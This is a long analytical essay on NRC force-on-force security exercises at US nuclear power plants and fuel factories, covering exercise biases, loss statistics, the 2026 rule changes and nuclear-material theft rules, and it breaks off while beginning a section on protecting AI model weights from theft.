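Failures by controllers can also make an exercise indeterminate, and the licensee usually supplies the controllers. A licensee whose guards have lost therefore has some reason to argue that a bad ruling spoiled the exercise. But an indeterminate result doesn't necessarily spare the licensee further scrutiny. At the plant where the guards left their posts, the attackers reached their targets in two of three exercises, and nobody could be sure whether the guards had neutralized them first, partly because of faulty laser gear and poorly trained controllers. The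 licensee told GAO that, before the NRC inspected the plant again, it had spent $37 million on improvements in six months. The changes included raising guard posts that had been at ground level and demolishing buildings that could hide attackers. This time the NRC concluded that the licensee had defended the plant adequately.

### Which side the artificialities favour

The CIMSEC essay *Did We Learn Anything From That Exercise?* sorts the artificial features of naval exercises into three classes. Some come from simulating combat, some from the particular goal of the exercise, and some from players who exploit the rules. Mock attacks on nuclear plants have all three, and most of the documented examples help the guards.

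The best evidence concerns advance warning. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a 2003 audit, covered all 80 evaluations that the NRC held between 1991 and 2001. Plants had up to a year's notice and could use it to strengthen their defences. In 45 evaluations the reports showed extra training, guards, barriers or defensive positions, and in 10 of these (22 per cent) the guards lost at least one exercise. In the other 35, plants used only the defences in their security plans, and in 19 of these (54 per cent) the guards lost at least one exercise.

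That gap is too large to dismiss as chance, but the comparison was not a controlled experiment, and the plants that prepared hardest may also have been better run. The records were also incomplete. An NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 evaluations used more guards than the security plan provided for, by an average of 80 per cent. If the official was right, at least seven of the 35 evaluations in the unprepared group also had extra guards, so preparation may have had an even larger effect than the figures suggest.

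Other features of those early exercises favoured the defence. The attackers were often guards or plant managers with no training in offensive tactics, and some had an interest in seeing the plant pass. The official in charge told GAO that the NRC left out some of the attackers' capabilities because too many plants would otherwise have lost, and the programme might have been ended. Most players carried rubber weapons, and in one exercise the referees could not tell when anyone had "fired" or whether a shot had hit, which could have helped either side.

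The NRC objected that GAO's audit was largely historical, and it has corrected the worst of these problems. In November 2000 it stopped plants from adding guards or barriers for the exercise, and it later introduced trained attackers and laser gear. The lasers exposed mistakes that rubber guns would have hidden, such as several guards at one plant shooting at attackers who were out of range.

By 2006, GAO staff had watched three inspections under the new programme and still found ways for guards to learn too much about an attack beforehand. Plants had 8 to 12 weeks' notice of the inspection, and the attacks usually began soon after the agreed period opened. During a safety tour before one exercise, an employee made gestures that might have revealed the targets. In another case, guards could see the attackers getting into their starting positions inside the fence. One plant also used volunteers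 with no security background as controllers.

*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* argued that the exercises tested none of real terrorists' three main advantages, which are speed, surprise and violence of action. POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, is a watchdog group. The criticism is strongest on surprise, since guards who know that an attack is coming tonight are unlikely to be bored or half asleep. It goes too far on speed, because the mock attackers still race the guards to the target, although safety rules slow them down. As for violence of action, no exercise can reproduce the fear that real gunfire would cause on both sides.

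The evidence of actual leaks is weaker. The NRC Office of the Inspector General watched exercises at three plants in the same period and found no sign that guards knew the scenario, but it learned that a plant employee on loan to the Nuclear Energy Institute might have passed on the date of a coming exercise. The Institute had hired Wackenhut, the company that guarded about half of US nuclear plants, to supply the mock attackers. The inspector general thought the precautions against a conflict of interest were reasonable but concluded that nobody could guarantee complete separation between the attackers and the guards.

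The industry has also complained of bias in the attackers' favour. The NRC's *Options and Recommendations for the Force-on-Force Inspection Program* (2016) reported that some outside parties thought the mock attackers used tactics that were unrealistic or went beyond the design basis threat, but had given no specific examples. An NRC working group compared the tactics with intelligence on terrorist training and attacks and found them consistent with both the threat and real groups. That answers the complaint about the attackers' general skill, but simulating a realistic tactic can still give them an unfair advantage, as with the simulated crawl through a drain. The attackers also benefit from a plan drawn up by inspectors who have studied the plant's written defences.

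Small artificialities can decide a close exercise. In the third ending above, the guards reached PB 10 seconds after it failed. Suppose a controller had held the attackers at PB's door for 30 seconds to settle a dispute, while guards elsewhere on the site kept running. PB would then have failed at 480 seconds, and the guards would have arrived with 20 seconds to spare. A hold that stopped everyone at once would not have changed the order of events. The Department of Energy allows both kinds of hold.

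Another problem is that exercises end when the guards stop the attack, so if they win at the outer fence, inspectors learn nothing about the guards inside the buildings. Officials at the Nuclear Energy Institute told GAO that exercises would be more valuable if the attackers could go on to challenge each layer of the defence. NRC officials thought the idea worth considering but would first have had to work out how to do it. Continuing the attack would leave the original result unchanged and show whether the inner defences could cope if the outer ones failed.

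The NRC has tried to reduce the amount of pretending in its exercises. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants*, which tracks the agency's response to the 2006 review, the NRC endorsed computer combat simulation to make its tabletop drills more realistic. After a 2014 review, NRC staff promised to work with the industry to cut the number of extensive simulations in live exercises, partly by using software to examine possible weaknesses. A computer can repeat the same attack hundreds of times, which no guard force can do, but its results depend on the programmers' assumptions about how people behave under fire.

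Critics also want the mock attacks to be more realistic, but in different ways. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC's Security Inspections at Nuclear Power Plants are Again under Attack* objects to strict limits on how much insiders can help plan the attack. *The Industry's War of Attrition on Force-on-Force Inspections* adds that overly prescriptive rules can stop inspectors from using tactics the plant doesn't expect. Fixed rules make rulings more consistent and disputes easier to settle, but they also help guards predict what the attackers will do.

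No public evidence gives a reliable figure for the net effect of these biases on today's exercises, but they suggest that a clear loss is more informative than a clear win. Guards who lose after weeks of notice, to attackers whose maximum number they know, probably have a real weakness, unless a badly simulated tactic beat them. A win under the same conditions is weaker evidence, because the guards might do worse on an ordinary night. As NRC staff warned, the 2026 change to a single NRC exercise makes each artificiality matter more, because inspectors no longer have a second exercise in the same visit to compare it with.

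## What a failure costs the plant, and what the results show

A lost exercise reveals a weakness at a plant that is still running, so the licensee may need a quick temporary fix, such as an extra guard or a closed-off route. The NRC's next step depends on how it rates the loss, and it gave every loss from 2018 to 2025 its lowest rating.

### From a lost exercise to a repeat

Under rules that took effect in January 2026, the NRC treated a lost exercise as a performance deficiency, meaning a failure the licensee could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Inspectors issued a Green finding, the least serious of four colour-coded levels, and later returned to review the corrections and run another exercise.

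If the guards lost again, inspectors would ask whether the corrections had failed or even contributed to the second loss, or whether the attackers had found something new. The agency could then run a third exercise, watch the licensee run one, or review the corrections again. No set number of losses led to a higher colour, but senior security managers could look further into a flaw that the process had missed.

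An indeterminate exercise could lead to a lighter follow-up than a loss, which always meant another NRC exercise. If inspectors had learned nothing usable, the NRC ran a new exercise. If they had learned something but several guards or the controllers had performed badly, the NRC could observe an exercise that the licensee ran. If the mistakes were isolated, it could review only the corrections. Licensees that lost therefore had a further reason to blame the result on a bad ruling.

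### The colour scale

Green means very low significance, White low to moderate, Yellow substantial and Red high. Once a licensee has corrected a Green problem, the NRC takes no further action. For the other colours it uses an "action matrix", a table that sets its response according to the number and seriousness of a plant's findings. The response can range from extra inspections to an order to shut the plant down. The public version shows a security finding only as Green or "greater than Green". The NRC instead gives violations at the two fuel factories one of four severity levels.

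A Green finding by itself therefore costs a licensee very little. The larger expense is repairing the defence, on which one plant spent $37 million in six months. In 2025 the NRC recorded 64 findings from 162 security inspections of all kinds, and none was above Green. Five of the 64 came from force-on-force inspections. The guards lost two exercises that year, so the other three findings presumably concerned different shortcomings.

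### Why losing every pump is only Green

The NRC made its rating rules for exercises public in September 2025, but they include no reason for the Green rating. Several arguments support that rating.

Nobody knows how likely an armed attack is. Engineers can estimate how much a faulty valve raises the chance of an accident, but they can't make a comparable estimate for terrorist attacks. The NRC has had the same difficulty with its one numerical indicator of security performance, which tracks how often a plant's intrusion sensors are out of service. It set the thresholds by professional judgement and left out the Yellow and Red bands because it had no risk basis for linking a poor score to a shutdown.

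A White finding would also punish some licensees for bad luck, because guards who would win nine exercises in ten still lose one in ten. The licensee starts compensating for the weakness immediately and the NRC soon tests the repair, so the danger should not last long. A harsher finding would give licensees more reason to dispute the scenario before the exercise.

The case against the rating is based on a comparison with how the NRC rates other security failings. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2026) explains how inspectors rate a badly protected drain or duct. They consider where it starts and ends, how long it was accessible, and how many barriers and sensors lie between it and a complete target set. An opening is always rated Green if it starts inside the protected area or if the licensee closes it quickly. But an opening that leads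 in from outside the fence, with few obstacles after it, can be rated Yellow even if nobody has tried to use it.

The rating for leaving a sensitive security document on a desk in an unlocked building outside the protected area can rise from Green to the more serious White if the document stays there long enough, whether or not anyone reads it. A licensee could therefore receive a worse rating for a misplaced document than for losing every pump in a target set during a mock attack observed by NRC inspectors.

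A lost exercise is often evidence of a real fault that existed before the exercise, even though the attack, unlike the drain and the document, was not real. For most other physical security failings, inspectors ask how likely attackers would be to notice and exploit the problem, and how badly it would weaken the defence. The NRC considers a fault built into a plant's procedures or training more exploitable than one person's mistake, because attackers can discover it by watching the site.

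Suppose the invented plant loses {T, PA, PB} because, under its written plan, nobody goes to PB until it is too late. Any attacker who studied the drills could exploit that. Now suppose the guards lose because one of them drops a radio, which no attacker could have planned on. The general method would probably rate the faulty plan above Green and the dropped radio Green, but under the exercise rules both losses were Green. The general method did apply to deficiencies from exercises that the guards won or that were indeterminate, so a licensee could get a worse colour for a faulty plan if its guards won than if they lost. A fixed Green is reasonable for bad luck or a single slip, but it understates the seriousness of a loss caused by the plan.

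### The record since 1991

Lyman reports that 27 of 57 plants, or 47 per cent, lost in the early programme. The Government Accountability Office's 2003 audit gives a lower share, with guards losing at least one exercise in 29 of 80 evaluations, or 36 per cent. If both sources counted the same thing, only two of the last 23 evaluations ended in a loss. A drop that sharp is possible, but it seems likelier that the two counts used different criteria or that the auditors' incomplete records missed some losses. It is safest to say that between a third and a half of the plants lost.

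Those figures count plants that lost at least once, so they look worse than later figures that count single exercises. If each plant had faced three independent attacks, plants would have lost about 14 per cent of attacks for 36 per cent of them to lose at least once. For 47 per cent of plants to lose at least once, they would have lost about 19 per cent of attacks.

According to *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (Holt and Andrews, 2012), a report for the US Congress, the NRC held 136 inspections from the start of the redesigned programme through 2010, usually with three mock attacks each. The attackers destroyed a complete target set ten times, or in about 2.5 per cent of roughly 408 attacks. Holt and Andrews say these losses indicated inadequate protection against the design basis threat, which sounds much more serious than "very low significance". The NRC told them that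 the plants had promptly added security measures.

| Period | Tests | Losses | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1998, according to Lyman | 57 plants | 27 plants | 47% of plants |
| 1991–2001, according to the 2003 audit | 80 evaluations | 29 evaluations | 36% of evaluations |
| 2004–2010 | About 408 attacks | 10 attacks | About 2.5% of attacks |
| 2018–2025 | Perhaps 240 exercises | 8 exercises | About 3% of exercises |
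| 2025 alone | 33 exercises | 2 exercises | 6% of exercises |

The fall in failures after 2004 is too large to be chance. It also came as the test got harder in important ways, with trained attackers, laser gear and a ban on adding guards for the test. Lyman, a strong critic of the NRC's recent decisions, agrees that plants have become much better at defending themselves since the 1990s.

The number of ineffective exercises each year from 2018 to 2025 was 1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and 2. The NRC published these counts without the total number of exercises for each year before 2025, so the table assumes about 30 a year. In 2025 the NRC held 33 exercises at 17 power plants and one fuel factory. Thirty were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. The agency cancelled three more, two because of bad weather and one because government funding had lapsed.

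Both of the 2025 losses must have been at power plants, because they led to Green findings and the NRC does not assign colours to findings at fuel factories. If they happened at different plants, 12 per cent of the plants tested that year lost an exercise. Lyman writes that about 5 to 10 per cent of plants still fail each year. This is roughly right as an average, but no plant lost an exercise in 2020 or 2024.

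### What two losses in 33 can support

Two losses in 33 exercises is a rate of 6 per cent, but the sample is so small that the exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 20 per cent. If the true loss rate were 20 per cent, 33 exercises would still produce two or fewer losses about 2.7 per cent of the time. If the marginal exercise also counts as a failure, the rate is 9 per cent and the interval is 2 to 24 per cent.

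Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because the calculation treats every exercise as an independent trial, while the two exercises at a plant usually test the same guard force and plan. Adding earlier years would make the estimate more precise. Eight losses in 240 exercises would give an interval of about 1.5 to 6.5 per cent, provided that the guess of 30 exercises a year is close and that the tests stayed equally hard.

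The results are much weaker evidence about any one plant. Guards who would lose one exercise in five have an 80 per cent chance of passing a single exercise. They have a 64 per cent chance of passing two, so when the NRC went from two exercises to one, the chance of catching them fell from 36 per cent to 20 per cent.

To be 95 per cent confident that a plant's guards lose fewer than one exercise in five, the NRC would need to see them win 14 in a row. At one exercise every three years, that would take about 40 years, and most of the original guards would have retired by then.

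A low average can also hide a few very weak plants. If guards at one plant in ten lost 40 per cent of exercises and guards at the other plants lost 2 per cent, the average loss rate would be 5.8 per cent, and 33 exercises would produce about two losses. The total would be about the same if guards at every plant lost 6 per cent of exercises.

In the mixed fleet, a plant would have a 10 per cent chance of being one of the weak ones before the exercise. Losing one exercise would raise that chance to 69 per cent, while winning would lower it only to 6 per cent. A loss is therefore a strong reason to test that plant again.

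### Why one year is hard to compare with another

The NRC describes the yearly count as stable, which fits the data, but the data would look much the same if security were getting worse. If the true average were one loss a year, about 37 per cent of years would have no losses, 37 per cent would have one, and the rest would have two or more. If the average doubled, about two-thirds of years would still have two or fewer.

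The NRC also tests different plants each year, taking three years to cover them all. Comparing whole cycles is fairer, and there were three losses in 2020–2022 and three in 2023–2025. But the pandemic disrupted the earlier cycle. In 2020 the NRC wrote a substitute procedure that limited contact between people, so some exercises in that cycle may have differed from normal ones.

Guards always know roughly when the mock attack will come, which also affects the results, although plants now get much less notice than in the 1990s. From 2027, a longer gap between the planning visit and the exercise will give the licensee an extra week to prepare and the attackers an extra week to rehearse. It is hard to guess which side will benefit more.

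The attacks vary even more, because inspectors tailor each one to the plant. Suppose guards lose 2 per cent of ordinary attacks and 10 per cent of hard ones. If the share of hard attacks rises from a quarter to a half, the loss rate rises from 4 to 6 per cent, even though the guards are no worse. Over 33 exercises, the average number of losses would rise from 1.3 to 2. The NRC has published no measure of difficulty that would explain such a change.

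The standard attacker has also changed. Holt and Andrews describe a 2007 revision that let attackers operate as several teams, enter at several points, and coordinate a vehicle bomb with another assault. The ten losses up to 2010 therefore occurred under two standards. In January 2009 a staff proposal to give the attackers further capabilities failed when the commissioners split two to two.

The definition of "ineffective" also changed. In its report for 2025, the NRC applied the term to any exercise in which the licensee did not show that it had carried out its protective strategy effectively. The January 2026 definition also required the loss of the complete target set.

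### The decision to stop giving verdicts

In April 2026 the commissioners approved a change in how the NRC describes the outcome of an exercise. The description will now focus on "learning and correcting any weaknesses", according to the NRC memorandum. Under the staff proposal for this change, the NRC would stop using the words "effective" and "ineffective". Losing an exercise would no longer be a performance deficiency or a finding in itself, though inspectors could still issue findings for other failings they saw. The licensee would have to correct its weaknesses, and inspectors would look at the corrections during routine inspections.

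NRC staff argued, correctly, that time-outs and simulations can skew the result. But the NRC already had a label, "indeterminate", for exercises spoiled by such problems, and it did not use that label in 2025. Either these problems rarely decided the outcome that year, or inspectors were too reluctant to say so when they did.

The staff argued more persuasively that the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenario planning. If a loss brings a finding and a repeat exercise, a licensee has a reason to contest every assumption that helps the attackers. The inspectors may then settle for an easier attack, and both sides argue when they could be looking for weaknesses. Industry representatives agreed, and told the NRC that they preferred an emphasis on improving protective strategies to "pass/fail" outcomes.

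It is uncertain how much difference this will make. The staff paper does not give the number of disputes or how often they weakened a scenario. Licensees also still have a financial reason to dispute scenarios, since repairs cost far more than a Green finding did. The planned scoring method addresses the disputes more directly, and the NRC could have tried it while keeping the verdicts.

Saving time was hardly a motive for the change, which the NRC estimated would save about two hours of paperwork per case. If a case means an exercise that a plant lost, that comes to about 16 hours from 2018 to 2025.

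### Accountability and the public record

NRC staff themselves raised the objection that, because the NRC would no longer issue violations for exercise outcomes, people might think licensees were less accountable for correcting what went wrong. The staff treated this as a problem of perception, but the old rules not only assigned a colour to a loss but also required the NRC to return, check the corrections and run another mock attack.

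Under the proposal, inspectors would check a sample of the corrections, so they might not look at a particular repair. The staff paper does not mention an automatic repeat after a loss, but it did propose a partial substitute, a second exercise during the same visit that would have been useful if the first revealed a weakness. The commissioners accepted the new approach to outcomes but rejected the second exercise. Unless the closed procedure requires a repeat, the NRC might not run another mock attack on a plant that lost for three years. In the meantime, the licensee would continue its own exercises, and the NRC is due to watch one of them.

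The change could also leave the public with less information. A written account of what the guards did wrong is more useful to an inspector than the word "ineffective", but the public can't read it. The yearly count of losses is crude, but it is almost the only measure outsiders have. If nobody records how often the attackers win, it will be harder for the NRC to spot a decline in performance and for outsiders to check how the NRC responds.

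The NRC could have stopped issuing a finding for a lost exercise and still published, once a year and without naming plants, how many times the attackers completed a target set. Licensees would then have had less to fear from a loss. There is a fairly good case for dropping the Green finding, since it did little besides irritate licensees. The case for no longer stating who won is much weaker, because whether the attackers completed a target set is a fact about the exercise, and the licensee needs to know it to learn from the exercise.

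### The rules now in force

The NRC's *Change Notice 26-026* (2026) introduced the current procedure, 71130.17, in June. *Change Notice 26-034* (2026) reduced the previous procedure, 71130.03, to "reference only" on 21 July. The inspection's purpose has not changed. According to the NRC basis document, it still includes demonstrating that the protective strategy works and that the guards can protect the plant against the design basis threat. Inspectors therefore still have to judge whether the defence succeeded, even if they no longer label the outcome.

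It is less clear whether the rule for an automatic Green finding still applies. The rule was in Part II of the manual's appendix on rating security problems. On 9 July the NRC revised the appendix and its technical basis, and the technical basis now describes three parts, numbered I, III and IV. The NRC's *Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026) describes no separate process for exercises, but a paragraph on appeals still names the office that handles force-on-force cases. A contents list that the NRC (2026) issued on 28 August also still includes the September 2025 version of Part II.

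The most likely explanation is that inspectors have stopped using Part II and the agency has not finished updating its manual. The new procedure is not public, so outsiders cannot confirm this.

Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act still requires the NRC to report to Congress each year, and the commissioners cannot waive that requirement. The report must describe the results of each security response evaluation and any relevant corrective action, and it goes to one committee in the Senate and one in the House in both classified and unclassified form. But the law does not prescribe labels for the results or a yearly total. NRC staff told the commissioners that the report's format would have to change because the agency would no longer formally determine outcomes.

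The report for 2025 came out after the April decision but kept the old labels, because it covered exercises under the old programme. The report for 2026 will have to cover both systems. The NRC could still label exercises from the first half of the year as effective, ineffective or indeterminate, but for those under the new procedure, it may publish only the number held.

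## Theft of nuclear material: when the attackers must also get away

Saboteurs only have to reach their target and wreck it, but thieves also have to carry something out. Two fuel factories, BWX Technologies in Lynchburg and Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, hold uranium that could be used in a bomb. The NRC calls them Category I fuel cycle facilities and stages mock attacks on them every three years, as it does at power plants. Guards at the fuel factories must show that they can prevent theft as well as sabotage.

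### The design basis threat of theft or diversion

Anyone who holds enough weapons-usable material is legally required to protect it against both theft and sabotage, under *§ 73.20 General performance objective and requirements* in the eCFR (the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations). NRC staff simplified this in their February 2026 paper when they wrote that the fuel factories defend against theft and reactors against sabotage.

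The attackers are nearly the same for theft as for sabotage. The eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* describes trained people who are willing to kill or be killed and who have automatic weapons, explosives and inside help. They may also use vehicle bombs and cyber attacks. The descriptions differ slightly on vehicles. Saboteurs may use them to bring people and equipment close to vital areas, while the theft description omits the destination, so it also covers a getaway car.

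### The formula quantity

The theft threat concerns a "formula quantity" of material. The eCFR's *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* sets this at 5,000 grams or more, calculated as follows:

grams = U-235 + 2.5 × (U-233 + plutonium)

U-235 and U-233 are the kinds of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. U-235 counts towards the threshold only if it makes up at least 20 per cent of the uranium. Five kilograms of U-235 reach the threshold, as do two kilograms of plutonium or U-233. A mixture of 3 kg of U-235 and 0.8 kg of plutonium also reaches it, because 3,000 g + 2.5 × 800 g = 5,000 g.

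The weight thieves have to carry depends on how enriched the uranium is. They would need 25 kg at 20 per cent enrichment, but only about 5.6 kg at 90 per cent. As metal, 5.6 kg would fit in a drink can.

The threshold is well below the amounts the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb (8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium). That leaves some margin if thieves get away with slightly more than the threshold.

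### From the vault to the fence

The eCFR's *§ 73.46 Fixed site physical protection systems, subsystems, components, and procedures* requires the fuel factories to have at least three physical barriers on the way to the material, compared with two on the way to a reactor's vital equipment. The perimeter has two separate barriers with sensors between them, and the inner one must delay people who try to leave without permission.

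Material that could go directly into a nuclear explosive must be kept in a vault when nobody is processing it. Attackers must not be able to reach it with a single action, such as one explosive charge, unless that action would also make the material impossible to remove. The vault must also delay removal of the material until guards who can defeat the design basis threat arrive. A vault could meet this requirement even if attackers opened the door, provided they could not take the material away before the guards arrived.

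Suppose attackers cross the fence of a fuel factory at 0 seconds. They break through the building's door at 110 seconds, open the vault at 290 and finish filling their bags at 350. They then run to a vehicle on the other side of the site, cut through the fence there and are outside at 480. The guards need 200 seconds to respond, like the faster guards at the invented reactor.

| First alarm | Guards in position | Where the attackers are | What the guards can still do |
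|---|---|---|---|
| Fence, 0 seconds | 200 seconds | Outside the closed vault | Keep them from the material |
| Building door, 110 seconds | 310 seconds | Inside the vault, filling bags | Keep them from leaving with it |
| Vault door, 290 seconds | 490 seconds | Outside the fence | Chase them |

If the same attackers had come to wreck something in the vault and needed 40 seconds to do it, they would have finished at 330 seconds. Guards who arrived at 310 seconds would have had 20 seconds to stop them, compared with 170 seconds to stop the thieves.

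The extra time also makes a later alarm useful. The guards need an alarm within 90 seconds to keep attackers out of the vault, so only the fence sensor helps. An alarm within 280 seconds is enough to stop them from leaving the site, so the sensor on the building door helps too. If the sensors are as reliable as those at the invented reactor, the chance of a timely alarm rises from 90 to 98 per cent.

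Some of that advantage depends on the route out, because attackers who leave through the hole they made on the way in don't have to cut the fence again. The inner fence is probably more useful against people who entered quietly or who work at the site.

Thieves can also divide their load. At the invented reactor, the guards could lose two pumps and still save the core with the third. But if three thieves each carry 2 kg of plutonium, the guards have to stop all three, because 2 kg is a formula quantity by itself.

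Outside help is more useful against thieves than against saboteurs, because thieves held inside the fence have not yet stolen anything, and time may favour the defenders. The eCFR's *§ 73.45 Performance capabilities for fixed site physical protection systems* therefore requires the guards to engage and impede attackers until outside forces arrive. The factory must have a tactical response team of at least five people, with more armed staff as the site requires.

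### Denial, containment and recovery

The Department of Energy (DOE) has names for these ways of stopping a theft. DOE's *CRD for Physical Protection of Safeguards and Security* (1997), a draft manual for the contractors who run its sites, describes when each applies:

- **Denial** means keeping attackers away from the material. The draft required it where access alone would create an unacceptable risk that someone could steal Category I material, scatter it, or set off a nuclear explosion on the spot.
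- **Containment** means keeping attackers from leaving with the material. It applied to Category II amounts, the next size down, and larger ones, if thieves could combine them into a Category I amount.
- **Recapture, recovery and pursuit** mean getting the material back. The draft required them if denial or containment failed, and noted that they depend on forces that can react quickly.

Some materials require denial because the attackers may not need to leave. If they could build a crude bomb from the material in the vault, they could finish at the target, as a saboteur does. At the invented factory, the guards would then have to stop them before the bomb was ready, which might be soon after the vault opened at 290 seconds, instead of by 480 seconds. But nobody could turn a weak uranium solution into a bomb during a gunfight, so guards could safely let attackers reach it if they were sure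 of stopping them at the fence.

Containment is also riskier than the timeline suggests, because the guards then face armed people who hold the material. The attackers might threaten to scatter it, or throw a bag of it over the fence to someone outside.

DOE's *Physical Protection Program* (2021) later applied the same ideas more generally. It told sites with the most sensitive material to plan for denial or containment, and also for recapture, recovery or pursuit by an armed force. On 5 August 2026 the department replaced that order with *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), under which each site develops its own strategy and submits it to a federal official for approval. A site can now fit its defences to its own buildings. But a contractor under pressure to save money has a reason to prefer containment, which may need fewer guards close to the vault, so the official has to notice if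 the material calls for denial.

Neither order covers the NRC-regulated work at the factories in Lynchburg and Erwin. The NRC's rules for these factories do not use DOE's terms but have similar requirements. Each factory must keep unauthorized people out of the areas that hold the material and allow only authorized amounts of it to leave. During an attack, the guards must get between the attackers and the material and intercept anyone leaving with it.

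The public rules do not specify whether a theft exercise is judged by containment or denial. A factory whose guards stop the thieves at the fence, after they have opened the vault, would pass a containment test but fail a denial test.

Recovery is a poor main defence, because thieves who have escaped can divide the material, hide it or take it abroad. It is still worth planning for, because stolen metal can't be copied as a file can, so getting all of it back undoes the theft. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends locating and recovering missing material quickly. Shipments are especially exposed because they have no vault or fence. One aim of an NRC transport rule is to help recovery, according to *10 CFR 73.37 vs. DOE CRDs* (2026), a comparison of federal rules by PHMSA, the US agency that regulates the transport of hazardous materials.

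### Partial thefts and thefts that add up

Thefts that each fall below a quantity threshold can add up to reach it, a problem that target sets do not have. After a failed sabotage attack, the licensee can repair the damaged pumps. Thieves who escape with 1.9 kg of plutonium have less than a formula quantity, but they keep what they took and need only another 100 grams to reach it.

An exercise that counted only complete formula quantities would treat that theft as a successful defence, even though it would be a disaster in practice. The NRC has separate protection requirements for smaller amounts, but the theft threat in its rules covers only formula quantities.

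DOE addresses part of this by considering "roll-up", in which thieves steal smaller amounts of material from several places to collect a larger one. DOE (1988) already required sites to analyse whether attackers could assemble a Category I amount from Category II amounts in this way. Under the 2021 order, a site had to protect the smaller stores at the higher level unless it showed that roll-up was not credible. If that conclusion relied on particular security measures, the site had to keep them in place. The 2026 order still requires sites to consider roll-up, but a federal official decides which arrangements of material need an analysis and how rigorous it must be.

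The NRC counts all the material at a licensee's sites as one stock if the sites are close enough together, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by dividing its uranium between neighbouring buildings.

DOE's thresholds also depend on the form of the material. EFCOG's *Termination of Safeguards Controls Best Business Practices* (2014), a guide from a group of DOE contractors, explains that sites rank materials by "attractiveness", or how useful they would be for making a weapon. The ranking depends on how much work it would take to convert the material and how well properties such as dangerous radiation protect it.

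| Form of material in DOE's 2026 order | Category I from, plutonium or U-233 | Category I from, U-235 |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled weapons | Any amount | Any amount |
| Pure products, such as metal parts | 2 kg | 5 kg |
| High-grade materials, such as oxides | 6 kg | 20 kg |
| Low-grade materials, such as weak solutions | Never | Never |

To combine different forms, analysts convert high-grade material into an equivalent amount of pure product, counting plutonium at a third of its weight and U-235 at a quarter. Suppose a site has 1.2 kg of plutonium metal in one room and 2.4 kg of plutonium as oxide in another. Each store alone is Category II, but together they are equivalent to 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 kg of metal, which is Category I. If the same thieves could reach both rooms, the site should defend them as one target.

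### Material accounting

An employee might steal a little at a time without a gunfight. At 20 grams of U-235 per shift, the employee would have a formula quantity after 250 shifts, or about a working year.

Exit searches are the main obstacle. The NRC requires at least two separate searches of everyone who leaves an area where the factory keeps or processes the material. Two people who have no access to that area must also search any vehicles, tools and rubbish that leave it. If two personal searches were independent and each found the material 90 per cent of the time, the thief would get past both on 1 per cent of trips, and the chance of doing that 250 times in a row would be practically zero. But the searches may not be independent. A thief who found a container that hid the material from both detectors could use it every day.

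Accounting provides a separate check. The NRC's rules on it are in Part 74 of the same title, which opens with the eCFR's *General Provisions*. The basic calculation compares what should be in the factory with what is there:

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a factory starts the month with 1,000 kg of U-235, receives 200 kg and ships 195 kg. It should have 1,005 kg left. If staff measure 1,004.6 kg, the difference is 400 grams.

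Uranium can appear to be missing when none has been stolen, because staff can count sealed containers exactly but have to estimate how much is in powders, solutions and the insides of pipes. If the typical error in the monthly difference between the records and the measured stock is 500 grams, a thief could take 400 grams every month without any single month looking unusual. Over a year, the thefts would add up to 4.8 kg, while independent errors would typically add up to only about 1.7 kg. Analysts who look at the running total are therefore much more likely to notice than those who judge each month separately.

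A thief can also leave something similar in place of the stolen material, or falsify the records. Under the 2026 DOE order, sites must consider substitution when they plan inventories, and their accounting systems must help detect false data. Their measurement programmes must be precise enough to detect theft. The federal official who approves the plan decides how often a site counts its material.

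Accounting can reveal a theft because less material is left behind. It usually does so after the material has gone, so it does little for denial or containment. However, the owner can use it to learn that there is material to recover, and to identify false alarms and false claims of theft.

### Exercises and violations at the fuel factories

The factories also have to practise against thieves between NRC inspections. Each shift must hold an exercise at least every four months, and one in three exercises must be force-on-force. The licensee must use them to show that it can respond to attempted theft. The NRC must observe one live exercise a year, and the licensee must give the agency 60 days' notice of it.

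In 2025 the NRC ran one force-on-force inspection at a fuel factory, designed to include two exercises. The inspection procedure, IP 96001, is secret, and the agency publishes the results only as part of a total that includes the power plants. Outsiders cannot tell whether the attackers tried to steal anything that year, or how much material they would have had to remove to win.

Violations at the fuel factories get severity levels instead of colours because the factories are outside the oversight programme for reactors. Level I is for violations that had, or could have had, serious consequences. Level II is for significant consequences, Level III for moderate ones, and Level IV for violations that are less serious but more than minor. The NRC can respond with a notice of violation, a fine, or an order that changes, suspends or revokes the licence. In 2025, the NRC inspected the factories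 six times and found three violations, all Level IV and all concerning access control.

In principle, the NRC could use these levels to treat a lost theft exercise more seriously than a lost exercise at a reactor, which always received a Green finding from 2018 to 2025. The NRC has not made public whether it would.

The April 2026 changes to reactor exercises do not automatically apply to the fuel factories. NRC staff said they would pursue the approved changes there "where appropriate", after coordinating with the two companies and with Naval Reactors, the government office in charge of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion. The same applies to the planned cap on how many threat attributes a scenario can combine. A cap could matter a lot in a theft exercise, because an insider who opens the vault and a vehicle waiting at the fence each leave the guards less time.

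## Target sets for model weights: any one complete copy is enough

Someone who steals an AI model copies its weights and leaves the owner's files unchanged, so counting the stock would not reveal the theft, as it can with uranium. The owner also has to protect many copies at once, because training and selling a large model requires keeping its weights in several places.

The weights are an attractive target because they hold the results of all the spending on training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organization RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that cost and needs only the architecture (the design that specifies how the weights fit together) and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent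 per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

An owner could add both to its target sets, but this would provide very little protection. Anyone can rent computers. Many employees have to know the architecture, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

### Where the copies are

RAND considers five settings where developers must protect weights: training, research, internal use, the public-facing service, and sites where another organization runs the model. A full inventory must also include storage and stray copies.

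| Place | Why weights are there | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
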